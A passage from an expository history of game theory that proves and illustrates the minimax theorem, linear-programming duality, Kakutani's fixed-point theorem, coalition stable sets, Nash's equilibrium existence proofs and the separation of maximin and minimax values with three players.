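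By induction, the smaller game without that row has a value, v′. If v′ were below v, the column player could shift his strategy slightly towards his optimal strategy in the smaller game. This would push the row player's payoff from every remaining row below v, and a small enough shift would also keep her payoff from the deleted row below v. He would then hold her to less than v in the full game, which is impossible. So v′ is at least v. The row player can guarantee v′ in the full game by ignoring the deleted row, so u is at least v, and therefore u and v are equal.

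Some of these facts about inequalities are much older than game theory. Paul Gordan showed in 1873 that for any matrix A, either Ax = 0 has a non-negative, nonzero solution x, or some y makes every entry of yA positive. Von Stengel derives the minimax theorem and Gordan's theorem from each other in about a page.

### Two linear programs

A linear program is the problem of making a linear expression as large or as small as possible when its variables must satisfy linear inequalities or equations. Each player in a two-player zero-sum game faces one. In the same two-by-two game, the row player chooses probabilities p₁ and p₂ for her rows and a number v:

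maximise v subject to 3p₁ − 2p₂ ≥ v, −p₁ + p₂ ≥ v, p₁ + p₂ = 1, p₁, p₂ ≥ 0

The column player chooses probabilities q₁ and q₂ for his columns:

minimise v subject to 3q₁ − q₂ ≤ v, −2q₁ + q₂ ≤ v, q₁ + q₂ = 1, q₁, q₂ ≥ 0

Her program has an inequality for each column, and his has one for each row. Each program is the dual of the other. By the strong duality theorem, if two dual programs both have feasible solutions, meaning solutions that satisfy all the constraints, then their best values are equal. The programs of a game always have feasible solutions, because any mixture satisfies the constraints if v is low enough in her program or high enough in his. Their best values are the maximin and minimax values, so the minimax theorem follows.

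We can also see the connection by solving one of the programs by hand. Voorneveld (2024), in *Von Neumann's minimax theorem through Fourier-Motzkin elimination*, proves the whole theorem by removing one unknown at a time. Substituting q₂ = 1 − q₁ in the column player's program gives 4q₁ − 1 ≤ v and 1 − 3q₁ ≤ v, so q₁ is at most (v + 1)/4 and at least (1 − v)/3. Such a q₁ exists only if (1 − v)/3 ≤ (v + 1)/4, that is, v ≥ 1/7. To remove q₁ we multiplied the inequality from the first row by 1/4 and the one from the second row by 1/3. These multipliers are in the ratio 3 to 4, so after rescaling they are the row player's optimal strategy, 3/7 and 4/7. In every finite two-player zero-sum game, the multipliers used to prove that the column player cannot do better can be rescaled in the same way into an optimal strategy for the row player.

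Voorneveld's argument uses only addition, multiplication and comparison of numbers, and no limits, so it works within the rational numbers. A game with rational payoffs therefore has a rational value and optimal strategies with rational probabilities.

George Dantzig, who was then developing linear programming, explained his ideas to von Neumann in October 1947. Von Neumann responded with a lecture on duality that Dantzig remembered as "eye-popping", and conjectured that duality was equivalent to the minimax theorem. He had already seen how to turn any game into a pair of linear programs.

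### From linear programs back to games

The other half of von Neumann's conjecture took much longer to settle. A general pair of dual programs has a table A with m rows and n columns and two lists of numbers, b and c:

maximise c·x subject to Ax ≤ b, x ≥ 0

minimise b·y subject to yA ≥ c, y ≥ 0

Here c·x stands for c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ, and b·y is defined similarly. If x and y are feasible, then c·x ≤ yAx ≤ b·y, so the first objective never exceeds the second. The hard part is showing that the two are equal for some feasible x and y.

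In 1951 Dantzig proposed a symmetric game with m + n + 1 pure strategies, one for each constraint of the first program, one for each of its variables, and one extra. The payoff to constraint i is aᵢⱼ against variable j and −bᵢ against the extra strategy, and the payoff to variable j against the extra strategy is cⱼ. Swapping the two strategies reverses the sign of the payoff, and all other payoffs are 0. The value of the game is 0, so some mixed strategy never loses on average. Let y, x and t be the probabilities that it gives to the constraints, the variables and the extra strategy. Then Ax ≤ tb, yA ≥ tc and b·y ≤ c·x. If t is positive, dividing everything by t gives feasible solutions of the two programs for which b·y is no larger than c·x. Since it can't be smaller either, both solutions are optimal.

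This argument fails if t is 0. In an example from von Stengel, the problem is to maximise x₂ subject to x₂ ≤ 1, with x₁ and x₂ non-negative, so the solution is x₂ = 1. In Dantzig's game the constraint beats x₂, x₂ beats the extra strategy, and the extra strategy beats the constraint, each by 1, while x₁ ties with everything. The game is therefore rock-paper-scissors with a fourth option that always ties. Playing the other three strategies with probability 1/3 each is optimal, and dividing the probability of x₂ by t gives the solution x₂ = 1. But playing x₁ every time is also optimal, and then t is 0 and the solution can't be recovered.

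Dantzig knew of this case. Textbooks usually handled it with Farkas's lemma, a theorem on linear inequalities that directly implies strong duality, which made the use of games unnecessary. Adler (2013), in *The equivalence of linear programs and zero-sum games*, repaired the argument without the lemma. He considered the problem of finding a non-negative x that satisfies Ax = b. When solving the game does not settle this problem, it still yields a non-negative, nonzero x̃ with Ax̃ = 0. Adding a large enough multiple of x̃ to any solution of Ax = b gives another solution, in which every variable that is positive in x̃ is also positive. We can therefore drop the non-negativity requirement on those variables, eliminate them from the equations, and play the game for the smaller problem. This settles the question after at most n rounds. Adler also derived Farkas's lemma from the minimax theorem,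 and showed how to solve the problem with a single game by putting an upper limit on the sum of the variables.

However, Brooks and Reny (2023) pointed out in *A canonical game* that Adler's single game solves a program only if we already know strong duality, whereas von Neumann's programs solve a game and prove the minimax theorem at the same time. They constructed a game, again with m + n + 1 strategies for each player, that both solves the programs and proves strong duality. The column player tries to present optimal solutions of the two programs, and the row player tries to find a constraint that they violate. Every equilibrium yields either a pair of optimal solutions or a pair x, y ≥ 0 with Ax ≤ 0, yA ≥ 0 and c·x > b·y. In the second case, if either program has a feasible solution, we can improve it without limit by moving in the direction of x or y, so the other program has none. The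 minimax theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, so strong duality follows. Von Stengel obtained a similar result by adding one row to Dantzig's game.

### Von Neumann's lemma and Kakutani's theorem

Von Neumann's 1937 paper approached the minimax theorem from economics. In his model of an expanding economy, process i consumes aᵢⱼ units of good j and produces bᵢⱼ units. If the processes run at intensities xᵢ and the goods have prices yⱼ, the ratio of income to costs is

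φ(x, y) = Σᵢⱼ bᵢⱼxᵢyⱼ / Σᵢⱼ aᵢⱼxᵢyⱼ

Von Neumann needed a saddle point of φ to show that the economy has an equilibrium. If every aᵢⱼ is 1 and the intensities and prices each add up to 1, the denominator of φ is 1, and φ is the expected payoff in a game whose payoffs are the bᵢⱼ. The minimax theorem is therefore a special case of the result that φ has a saddle point.

Von Neumann proved the general result from a lemma about two sets of pairs. Let K and L be closed, bounded, convex sets, and let S and T be closed sets of pairs (x, y) with x in K and y in L. Suppose that for every x, the set of y with (x, y) in S is non-empty and convex, and that for every y, the set of x with (x, y) in T is non-empty and convex. Then S and T have a pair in common. In a zero-sum game, let S contain the pairs in which y is a best response to x, and T the pairs in which x is a best response to y. A pair in both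 sets is a saddle point.

The Japanese mathematician Shizuo Kakutani found a simpler statement with the same consequences. Kakutani (1941), in *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*, considered functions that assign a set of points, and not just one point, to each x. Suppose that

- S is a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set in a Euclidean space (a line, a plane or a space of any finite dimension);
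- Φ assigns to each point x of S a non-empty, closed, convex subset Φ(x) of S;
- whenever points xₙ converge to x, and points yₙ chosen from Φ(xₙ) converge to y, the limit y belongs to Φ(x).

Then some point x of S belongs to its own set Φ(x).

Brouwer's theorem is the case in which every Φ(x) is a single point. Kakutani reduced the general case to it when S is a simplex, which is a triangle or its counterpart in another dimension. He divided S into small simplices, chose one point from the set that Φ assigns to each corner, and filled in the values between the corners by averaging. This gives a continuous function, which has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. As the division becomes finer, a sequence of these fixed points converges to a limit x. Each fixed point is a weighted average of the points chosen for nearby corners, so x is a weighted average of points of Φ(x) and belongs to Φ(x)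 because that set is convex.

Without convexity, there may be no fixed point. On the interval from 0 to 1, let Φ(x) be {1} when x is below 1/2, {0} when x is above 1/2, and {0, 1} when x is exactly 1/2. This Φ meets every other condition, but no x belongs to Φ(x). In matching pennies, let x be the probability that the row player shows Head. The column player responds to x, and the row player then responds to the column player. If both may use only pure responses, the result is Φ. If they may also mix, Φ(1/2) becomes the whole interval, and 1/2 is a fixed point.

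Von Neumann's lemma follows from Kakutani's theorem if we let Φ(x, y) be the set of all pairs (x′, y′) for which (x′, y) is in T and (x, y′) is in S. Any pair (x, y) that belongs to Φ(x, y) is in both S and T. The derivation uses the zero-sum condition only at the end, to show that a pair of best responses is a saddle point. Nash could therefore use Kakutani's theorem in 1950 for games that are not zero-sum.

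### Coalitions

In the last part of his 1928 paper, von Neumann considered zero-sum games with three players, and the 1944 book extended his approach to any number. Players in such games can form coalitions, so he asked what each possible coalition could achieve. Nakayama describes the method in *The Dawn of Modern Theory of Games*. A coalition plays a two-player zero-sum game against a coalition of everyone else. Each coalition chooses a joint plan, or draws one from a lottery of its own, and its members add their payoffs together. Because all the payoffs add up to zero, one side's total is minus the other's.

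The minimax theorem gives the game between a coalition S and the remaining players a value, which von Neumann and Morgenstern took as the worth of the coalition, v(S). Without the theorem, the worth of S might depend on which side had to reveal its plan first. The opponents' worth is −v(S), and the worth of all players together is 0. Two coalitions S and T with no members in common never lose by uniting, since their members can keep playing the strategies that secured v(S) and v(T) separately, so v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

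With three players, this leaves only three numbers to find. Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the amounts that the players can each secure alone against the other two. Players 1 and 2 can secure −v₃ together, so they gain −(v₁ + v₂ + v₃) by forming an alliance. The formula is symmetric in the three players, so every pair gains the same amount. If this gain is zero, nobody has a reason to form an alliance.

### The three-person majority game

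The simplest game in which alliances matter is the three-person majority game. Each player secretly names one of the other two. If two players name each other, they receive 1/2 each, and the third pays 1. If no two players name each other, nobody pays anything. Suppose that players 1 and 2 form a coalition. Their joint payoffs are:

| | 3 names 1 | 3 names 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 names 2, 2 names 1 | 1 | 1 |
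| 1 names 2, 2 names 3 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 1 names 3, 2 names 1 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Both name 3 | −1/2 | −1/2 |

The first row is best for the coalition whatever player 3 does, so the coalition is worth 1 and player 3 alone is worth −1. By symmetry, every pair is worth 1 and every single player −1. The two-player analysis ends here, without determining which pair will form or how its members will share the gain.

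Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that players could make payments to one another, and looked for sets of divisions of the money. The shares in a division, or imputation, must add up to the worth of all the players together, here 0, and each player must get at least what they can secure alone, here −1. One division dominates another if every member of some coalition prefers it and the coalition can secure its members' total share of it without outside help. A solution, now usually called a stable set, is a set of divisions in which none dominates another and every division outside the set is dominated by at least one inside it.

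In the majority game the divisions (1/2, 1/2, −1), (1/2, −1, 1/2) and (−1, 1/2, 1/2) form a solution. Moving from one of them to another benefits only one player, who cannot act alone, so none dominates another. In any other division at least two players receive less than 1/2, because if two players received at least 1/2 each, the third would have to receive exactly −1, and the division would be one of the three. Two players who each receive less than 1/2 can do better by forming a pair and taking 1/2 each.

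There are many other solutions. In one kind, which Nakayama calls discriminatory, players 1 and 2 give player 3 a fixed amount, from −1 up to but not including 1/2, and divide the remainder in any way that leaves each with at least −1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted each solution as a possible standard of behaviour in a society, so the theory could explain why a custom might be stable but not which custom would arise. Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, sets out a stricter requirement, that every coalition must receive at least its worth. The divisions that satisfy it form the core. The majority game's core is empty, because each of the three pairs would need at least 1, and the three pairs' payoffs would then add up to at least 3. But that sum counts each player twice, so it must equal twice the total of 0, which is 0.

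### The fictitious player

The games so far have all been zero-sum. To cover other games, von Neumann and Morgenstern added a fictitious player, who makes no choices and receives minus the total of everyone else's payoffs. This turns any n-player game into a zero-sum game with n + 1 players. The real players have the same strategies and payoffs as before, so the equilibria do not change.

In the two drivers' game, each driver gets 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 if they crash, so the fictitious player gets −2 when they pass safely and 0 when they crash. If this player could bargain, it would pay one of the drivers to crash. Alone, a driver can secure 1/2 by tossing a coin to choose a side, and the fictitious player can be sure only of −2, for a total of −3/2. Together they could hold the other driver to 1/2 and so secure −1/2, a gain of 1 from an alliance that makes no sense in the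 original game. Von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore had to keep the fictitious player out of the bargaining.

The definition of a coalition's worth is also harder to defend in games that are not really zero-sum. For example, a driver alone is worth only 1/2 if we assume that the other driver is trying to crash.

The fictitious player also shows that the minimax theorem depends on there being only two players, as well as on their payoffs adding up to zero. Adding this player turns the drivers' game into a three-player zero-sum game, but the game keeps its three equilibria, which have different payoffs and are not interchangeable. If every three-player zero-sum game had equilibria like those of a two-player zero-sum game, so would every two-player game, zero-sum or not.

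## 1950–1951: Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had one theory for two-player zero-sum games and another, about coalitions, for all other games. Nash came to Princeton as a graduate student in September 1948, aged twenty, and within fourteen months he had a single theory that covered both kinds of game for players who cannot make binding agreements. Its central result is that every finite game has an equilibrium. Nash gave a different proof of this theorem in each of three works: a short note in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 1950, his doctoral thesis in May 1950, and a paper in the *Annals of Mathematics* in September 1951.

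### Best responses and Kakutani's theorem

A profile is a list of mixed strategies, one for each player. In the 1950 note, Nash said that one profile counters another if every player's strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a profile that counters itself.

Let Φ(s) be the set of profiles that counter the profile s. Kakutani's theorem provides a profile that belongs to its own set Φ(s), as long as three conditions hold:

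- *The profiles form a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set.* One player's mixed strategies form a simplex: a line segment if she has two pure strategies, a triangle if she has three, and so on. A profile takes one point from each player's simplex, and the set of all such combinations is closed, bounded and convex.
- *Each Φ(s) is non-empty, closed and convex.* In a finite game, a player always has a best response to the others' strategies in s. If two of her strategies are best responses, so is any mixture of them. Her best responses therefore form a convex set, and the same holds for whole profiles, player by player. That Φ(s) is closed follows from the next condition, with every Pₖ equal to s.
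- *Countering survives limits.* Suppose that profiles Pₖ converge to P, that profiles Qₖ converge to Q, and that each Qₖ counters Pₖ. Then no strategy r earns a player more against the others' strategies in Pₖ than her strategy in Qₖ does. Both payoffs vary continuously, so the inequality still holds in the limit, and Q counters P.

In matching pennies, Φ(s) is usually a single corner of the square of possible profiles. It is a whole side when one player shows heads exactly half the time, and the entire square when both do. Only that last profile belongs to its own Φ(s).

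The argument does not use the zero-sum condition or limit the number of players. Von Neumann's condition (K) required a single function to behave well in both players' choices. Nash needed much less, because each player has her own payoff function, which only has to behave well when she changes her own strategy. Two opponents who randomise independently can violate (K), but they cause no difficulty in Nash's proof because each is a separate player with her own best responses. Nash credited the mathematician David Gale with the idea of using Kakutani's theorem to simplify the proof.

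### A continuous map built from gains

Best responses can jump, as they do in matching pennies, so Brouwer's theorem, which needs a continuous function, does not apply to them directly.

In his thesis, Nash avoided this problem by replacing the jump with a continuous rule. For each whole number λ, each player spreads her probability over the pure strategies whose payoffs come within 1/λ of the best one, with more weight on the better ones. By Brouwer's theorem, this rule has a fixed point. As λ grows, some sequence of these fixed points converges to a profile s\*. If a pure strategy earns less than the best one against s\*, the rule gives it probability zero at the fixed points in this sequence once λ is large enough, so it also has probability zero in s\*. Therefore s\* is an equilibrium.

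The 1951 paper needs only one map and no limit. Let uᵢ(s) be player i's expected payoff at the profile s, and uᵢ(a, s) her payoff if she switches to the pure strategy a while the others keep to s. Her gain from switching, counted as zero if she would lose, is

φᵢ(a) = max(0, uᵢ(a, s) − uᵢ(s))

Nash then defined a map T that adds these gains to her current probabilities sᵢ(a) and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1 again:

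sᵢ′(a) = (sᵢ(a) + φᵢ(a)) / (1 + Σ_b φᵢ(b))

The denominator is never below 1, so T is continuous. It sends profiles to profiles, and by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point.

The fixed points of T are exactly the equilibria. At an equilibrium nobody can gain by switching, so every φᵢ(a) is zero and T changes nothing. For the converse, suppose T leaves s unchanged, and take any player i. Her payoff uᵢ(s) is a weighted average of the payoffs from the pure strategies she uses, so at least one of these, say a, earns no more than the average. Its gain φᵢ(a) is therefore zero, and T changes its probability from sᵢ(a) to sᵢ(a) divided by 1 + Σ_b φᵢ(b). But T leaves s unchanged and sᵢ(a) is positive, so the denominator is 1 and all her gains are zero. No pure strategy does better than sᵢ, so no mixture does either. This is true of every player, so s is an equilibrium.

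Suppose we apply T to matching pennies, starting with both players showing Head for certain. The column player loses a dollar and would win one by showing Tail, so his gain from Tail is 2 and his gain from Head is 0. His new probabilities are (1 + 0)/3 = 1/3 for Head and (0 + 2)/3 = 2/3 for Tail. The row player has nothing to gain by switching, so she stays at Head. Her average payoff is now −1/3, and Tail would bring her 1/3, so applying T again moves her to 3/5 on Head and 2/5 on Tail. The column player still gains from Tail, so the same step moves him to 1/5 on Head.

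Repeating T does not lead to the equilibrium in this game. If the probabilities of Head are 1/2 + x for the row player and 1/2 + y for the column player, with x and y small, one step of T changes them to roughly 1/2 + x + y and 1/2 + y − x. The distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of about √2, and the pair spirals outwards. In *Dynamics of the Nash Map* (2007), Becker, Chakrabarti and colleagues call T a "better response map", because players move towards strategies that beat their current average and not straight to the best one. They show that when each of two players has two strategies, repeating T can lead to only three kinds of behaviour, illustrated by the Prisoner's Dilemma, matching pennies and Chicken. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that T has a fixed point, but not that repeating T leads there.

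The hard part of the 1951 proof is therefore Brouwer's theorem. In *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean*, Lyu and Li (2026) wrote out the whole chain of reasoning for the proof-checking program Lean. Of their 4,768 lines, 584 deal with games and 2,600 with a combinatorial theorem by Herbert Scarf, from which they derive Brouwer's theorem.

Lyu and Li's proof of Brouwer's theorem starts with a continuous map f from a simplex to itself and a fine grid of points in the simplex. The coordinates of a point x and of its image f(x) both add up to 1, so there is at least one coordinate that f does not lower. Lyu and Li label each grid point with such a coordinate. Scarf's theorem gives a small cluster of grid points and a set C of coordinates such that each coordinate in C labels some point in the cluster and every coordinate outside C is close to zero throughout the cluster. As the grid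 becomes finer, a sequence of these clusters shrinks to a single point z. The coordinates of z outside C are zero, so those in C add up to 1, and by continuity f lowers none of them. It cannot raise any either, because the coordinates of f(z) also add up to 1, so f(z) = z.

Nash also used the map T to prove that every finite game has a symmetric equilibrium, meaning one that every symmetry of the game leaves unchanged. A symmetry is a relabelling of the pure strategies, and possibly of the players, that preserves the payoffs. Since T does not depend on the labels, it sends symmetric profiles to symmetric profiles. These form a closed convex set, so Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point among them. The symmetric equilibrium may be worse for the players than the others. In the game of the two drivers, exchanging left and right for both of them is a symmetry. The only equilibrium it leaves unchanged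 is the one in which each driver tosses a coin, which is the worst of the three.

### From an equilibrium to the minimax theorem

In the two-player zero-sum case, as Nash remarked in the 1950 note, the existence of an equilibrium is equivalent to von Neumann's theorem. We have already seen that a pair of optimal strategies is an equilibrium. For the other direction, let (x\*, y\*) be an equilibrium and let u be the row player's payoff. Then

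1. u(x\*, y\*) = max_x u(x, y\*) ≥ min_y max_x u(x, y)
2. u(x\*, y\*) = min_y u(x\*, y) ≤ max_x min_y u(x, y)
3. max_x min_y u(x, y) ≤ min_y max_x u(x, y)

The equality in line 1 holds because x\* is a best response to y\*. The equality in line 2 holds because y\* is a best response to x\*, and the column player, whose payoff is −u, does best by minimizing u. Line 3 holds in every game. Together, these lines imply that the maximin value, the minimax value and u(x\*, y\*) are equal.

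Line 2 is the step that fails in other games. If the column player has his own payoff function w, then y\* maximises w(x\*, y) but need not minimise u(x\*, y). The row player may then get much less than her equilibrium payoff if he plays something other than y\*.

Lines 1 and 3 still hold. In any finite game, an equilibrium gives each player at least her minimax value, because her strategy is a best reply to what the others do. In a two-player game, the row player's minimax value equals her maximin value whatever the column player's payoffs are. Both values depend only on her payoff u, so we can apply von Neumann's theorem to the zero-sum game in which the column player gets −u. The theorem still gives the amount she can guarantee, but outside zero-sum games it no longer determines her equilibrium payoff or implies that her equilibrium strategy is safe.

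### Solvable games

Nash's 1951 paper extends part of the theory of zero-sum games to other games. Nash called a game solvable if its equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that the players can each choose any of their equilibrium strategies independently and still be in equilibrium. He called the set of all equilibria of such a game its solution. Two-player zero-sum games are always solvable, and their solutions are the pairs of optimal strategies. In any solvable game, each player's equilibrium strategies form a convex set with finitely many corners, just as optimal strategies do in a two-player zero-sum game.

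Nash could not keep a single value for every game. He defined a player's upper value v⁺ as her highest payoff at any equilibrium and her lower value v⁻ as her lowest, and said that the game has a value for her if the two are equal. These numbers compare her payoffs at different equilibria, not what she can guarantee with what her opponents can hold her to. She may get less than v⁻ if someone departs from equilibrium.

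Four of the small examples in the paper show what can happen. The first player chooses a or b, the second chooses α or β, and each entry gives the first player's payoff and then the second's:

| | a, α | a, β | b, α | b, β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 2 | 1, 1 | −10, 10 | 10, −10 | −1, −1 |
| Example 3 | 1, 1 | −10, −10 | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |
| Example 4 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Example 5 | 1, 2 | −1, −4 | −4, −1 | 2, 1 |

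In Example 3 both players get 1 if they match and lose 10 if they don't. The game has three equilibria: (a, α), (b, β), and the one in which both players choose each of their strategies with probability 1/2. Each player's payoff is 1 at the first two and (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5 at the third, so v⁺ is 1 and v⁻ is −4.5. If the first player follows (a, α) and the second follows (b, β), they end up at (a, β) and lose 10 each.

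This is the game of the two drivers with each payoff d replaced by 11d − 10. The change doesn't affect the players' best responses, so the equilibria are the same, but the larger numbers make it easier to see where the minimax argument fails. The players' payoffs are identical, so at (a, α) the second player's choice of α is as good for the first player as it is for him. Line 2 above would require α to be the choice that hurts her most, but that is β. Her strategy a earns 1 at this equilibrium but guarantees only −10. The even mixture guarantees −4.5, the most that any strategy can. Both players use it in the third equilibrium, whose strategies Nash noted have "maxi-min and mini-max properties", but that equilibrium gives them the lowest payoff of the three.

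Example 4 shows that interchangeable equilibria do not guarantee a value. Each player's payoff there depends only on what the other does, so every strategy is always a best response and every pair of strategies is an equilibrium. The game is solvable, but its equilibrium payoffs range from 0 to 1. In Example 2, the only equilibrium is (b, β), and each player has the value −1 and can guarantee it by playing b or β. But both would prefer (a, α), whereas in a two-player zero-sum game no outcome is better for both players than another. The payoffs in Example 2 follow the pattern of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Nash's thesis adviser, Albert Tucker, invented in the spring of 1950 for a talk to psychologists at Stanford.

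For games that are not solvable, Nash defined a sub-solution as a set of interchangeable equilibria that stops being interchangeable if any other equilibrium is added. Every finite game has at least one sub-solution, and Example 3 has three, each consisting of a single equilibrium. The definition gives players no rule for choosing among sub-solutions.

### Why a fixed point and not a separating line

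We can write the conditions for an equilibrium of a two-player game in a form that shows why linear inequalities are enough for zero-sum games only. Let aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ be the two players' payoffs when the first plays row i and the second plays column j. The mixed strategies x and y form an equilibrium exactly when there are numbers v and w for which

- Σⱼ aᵢⱼyⱼ ≤ v for every row i,
- Σᵢ bᵢⱼxᵢ ≤ w for every column j,
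- Σᵢⱼ (aᵢⱼ + bᵢⱼ)xᵢyⱼ = v + w.

The first two conditions imply that the first player's expected payoff is at most v and the second's is at most w. The third makes the payoffs sum to v + w, so each payoff equals its upper limit and neither player can do better. Conversely, any equilibrium satisfies all three conditions when v and w are the players' payoffs.

In a zero-sum game, every aᵢⱼ + bᵢⱼ is zero, so the third condition reduces to v + w = 0. All the conditions are then linear in the unknowns, and separating two convex sets, or eliminating one unknown at a time, is enough to find a solution. In any other game, the third condition generally contains products of the unknowns xᵢ and yⱼ.

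The solutions of a system of linear inequalities always form a convex set, but the equilibria of a game need not. In Example 3, take the point a quarter of the way from (a, α) to (b, β), where both players use their first strategy with probability 3/4. Strategy a then earns the first player 3/4 − 10/4 = −1.75, and b earns her −7.25, so she should play a for certain, and the point is not an equilibrium. The midpoint of the same line, where both players mix their strategies evenly, is an equilibrium.

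For three-player games, a proof by linear inequalities cannot work in general, even if it picks out only one equilibrium and ignores the rest. If linear inequalities with rational coefficients have a solution, they have a rational one, as in Voorneveld's proof of the minimax theorem. But a three-player poker game that Nash solved in the 1951 paper has rational payoffs and a single equilibrium, whose probabilities involve √321.

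*Error in Nash existence proof* (Stein, 2010) describes how an attempt to avoid fixed points ran into the same kind of obstacle. Stein, Pablo Parrilo and Asuman Ozdaglar started from a proof by Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler, which uses the minimax theorem to show that every finite game has a correlated equilibrium, a weaker notion in which players may follow a shared random signal. The three researchers imposed more and more symmetry on such equilibria by having the players play many copies of the game at once, so that only mixtures of Nash equilibria would remain in the limit. Hart and Eran Shmaya found the mistake. One step needed a mixed strategy whose probabilities could be calculated from an opponent's probabilities α and β by ordinary arithmetic, but Hart gave a game in which one of those probabilities has to be √α/(√α + √β). Stein reported that nobody had repaired the proof.

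In their original paper, the three listed the kinds of proof of Nash's theorem that they knew. Besides fixed-point theorems, there is an algorithm that follows a path to an equilibrium, and a topological argument by Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens that considers all games of a given size at once. They judged that both are close relatives of the fixed-point proof. Even a very short proof in *Forecast Hedging and Calibration (2022)* does not escape. It rests on a theorem about any continuous function f that assigns to each point of a closed, bounded, convex set C a list of numbers with as many entries as the point has coordinates. For some y in C,

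f(y)·(c − y) ≤ 0 for every c in C

If C is a compact convex set in ℝⁿ and f is a continuous map from C to ℝⁿ, then some y in C satisfies (c − y) · f(y) ≤ 0 for every c in C. To derive Nash's theorem from this one, let C be the set of mixed-strategy profiles, and let f(y) list what each player's pure strategies would earn against the other players' strategies in y. If c differs from y only in player i's strategy, the left-hand side is what player i would gain by switching. No player can gain by switching, so y is an equilibrium. The same theorem also implies Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For a continuous map g from C to itself, let f(x) = g(x) − x and c = g(y). The inequality then makes the squared length of f(y) at most zero, so g(y) = y.

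*A generalisation of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals (2013)* notes that the theorems of Brouwer, Kakutani and Nash have no constructive proofs, which is a drawback of using such theorems. A constructive proof gives a procedure for building the object whose existence it asserts. Constructive proofs exist only for approximate versions, in which, for example, no player can gain more than some small amount by switching strategies. Voorneveld's proof, by contrast, calculates an optimal strategy exactly.

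### Two readings of an equilibrium

Nash's theorem proves that every finite game has an equilibrium, but it does not show why anyone should play one. In a zero-sum game, a player can justify an optimal strategy by the payoff it guarantees, whatever she expects her opponent to do. In other games, an equilibrium needs a different justification. Nash offered two in the last pages of his thesis. He included neither in his other publications, and one remained largely unknown for decades.

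The better-known reading concerns a game that people play only once. Nash asked what a rational prediction of rational players' behaviour would be. He assumed that the prediction should be unique, that the players should be able to work it out, and that knowing it should not give any of them a reason to deviate from it. A prediction that is not an equilibrium fails the last test, because at least one player who expects the others to conform would do better by deviating. Nash called this reading "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation", since the players must know the full structure of the game.

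Solvable games are important because of the requirement of uniqueness. If the equilibria are interchangeable, it is enough to predict that each player will use some equilibrium strategy, and the players need not coordinate. In Example 3 they are not interchangeable, so this prediction would allow (a, β), where both players lose 10. Nash thought there are sometimes good reasons to narrow the equilibria down to a single sub-solution. In Example 5, (a, α) is better for the second player and (b, β) for the first, and he wrote, without giving details, that "empirical tests" showed a tendency towards (a, α).

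*The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) records a seminar held in the week when Nash, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten received the Nobel prize in economics, and it includes a later explanation of this tendency. Eric van Damme applied a criterion of Harsanyi and Selten's that compares equilibria by the product of the players' losses from deviating. At (a, α) the first player would lose 5 and the second 6, so the product is 30. At (b, β) they would lose 3 and 2, so the product is 6. Therefore (a, α) is the less risky equilibrium. But this criterion adds an assumption about how people choose that is not part of the definition of equilibrium.

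The other justification, which Nash called the "mass-action" interpretation, requires neither rationality nor knowledge of the game. Each position in the game has a population of participants, and each round of play draws one at random from every population. The participants gradually learn how well each pure strategy pays. Suppose the share of each population using each strategy has become stable. These shares are formally the same as mixed strategies, and they are independent across populations because the participants do not collaborate. If people use only the strategies that their experience shows to be best, every strategy in use is a best response to the shares in the other populations. The shares therefore form an equilibrium, although no individual has to randomise or predict anything. Nash expected only an approximate equilibrium in practice, since people's information and the stability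 of the shares would be imperfect.

Much depends on the assumption that the shares settle down. If we treat the probabilities in the map T as shares of two populations, T describes people who drift towards strategies that do better than average, and in matching pennies the shares move away from the equilibrium. Jörgen Weibull's contribution to the 1994 seminar shows that the way people adapt also matters. If some of them try any strategy that would beat the average, including one that nobody is using, shares that have stopped changing must form an equilibrium. If people only copy strategies that are already in use, this may fail. In Example 2, a population in which everyone plays (a, α) would never discover b or β. That state is unstable, however, because a few people who tried b or β would get a payoff of 10 and others would begin to copy them. Weibull shows that under a broad class of such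 imitation rules, every stable state is an equilibrium. Biologists arrived at similar ideas independently in the 1970s, with natural selection instead of learning.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already used something like the first justification, but only for two-player zero-sum games. According to van Damme, they held that players in all other games would have reason to form coalitions and make payments outside the rules, so a theory that ignored this could not be satisfactory. Nash replied that one could treat the negotiations as moves in a larger game, whose players cannot make binding agreements beyond its rules, and look for the equilibria of that game. He reported finding values for all finite two-person cooperative games in this way. The approach gives a definite answer only if the larger game has a single equilibrium or there is some reason to select one. Example 3 raises the same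 difficulty.

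## From 1950: why maximin and minimax separate with three players

With three players, a player's maximin and minimax values can differ, even in mixed strategies and even if the payoffs sum to zero. This happens because two opponents who randomise separately can't produce every probability distribution over their joint actions. Every such game still has an equilibrium, by Nash's theorem.

### Three coins

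Three players each put down a coin, showing Head or Tail. If all three coins match, nobody pays anything. Otherwise player 1 receives 1, and players 2 and 3 pay 1/2 each. Players 2 and 3 therefore always want the same thing, and it is the opposite of what player 1 wants. These are player 1's payoffs:

| | 2 and 3 show Head | 2 shows Head, 3 shows Tail | 2 shows Tail, 3 shows Head | 2 and 3 show Tail |
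|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows Head | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 1 shows Tail | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose player 1 goes first and reveals that she will show Head with probability p. She gets 1 − p on average if both opponents show Head, p if both show Tail, and 1 if they show different sides. The worst of these is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is highest at p = 1/2, so her maximin value is 1/2. Whether the opponents can coordinate a lottery makes no difference here, because players who reply never gain by randomising and only have to agree in advance on one column.

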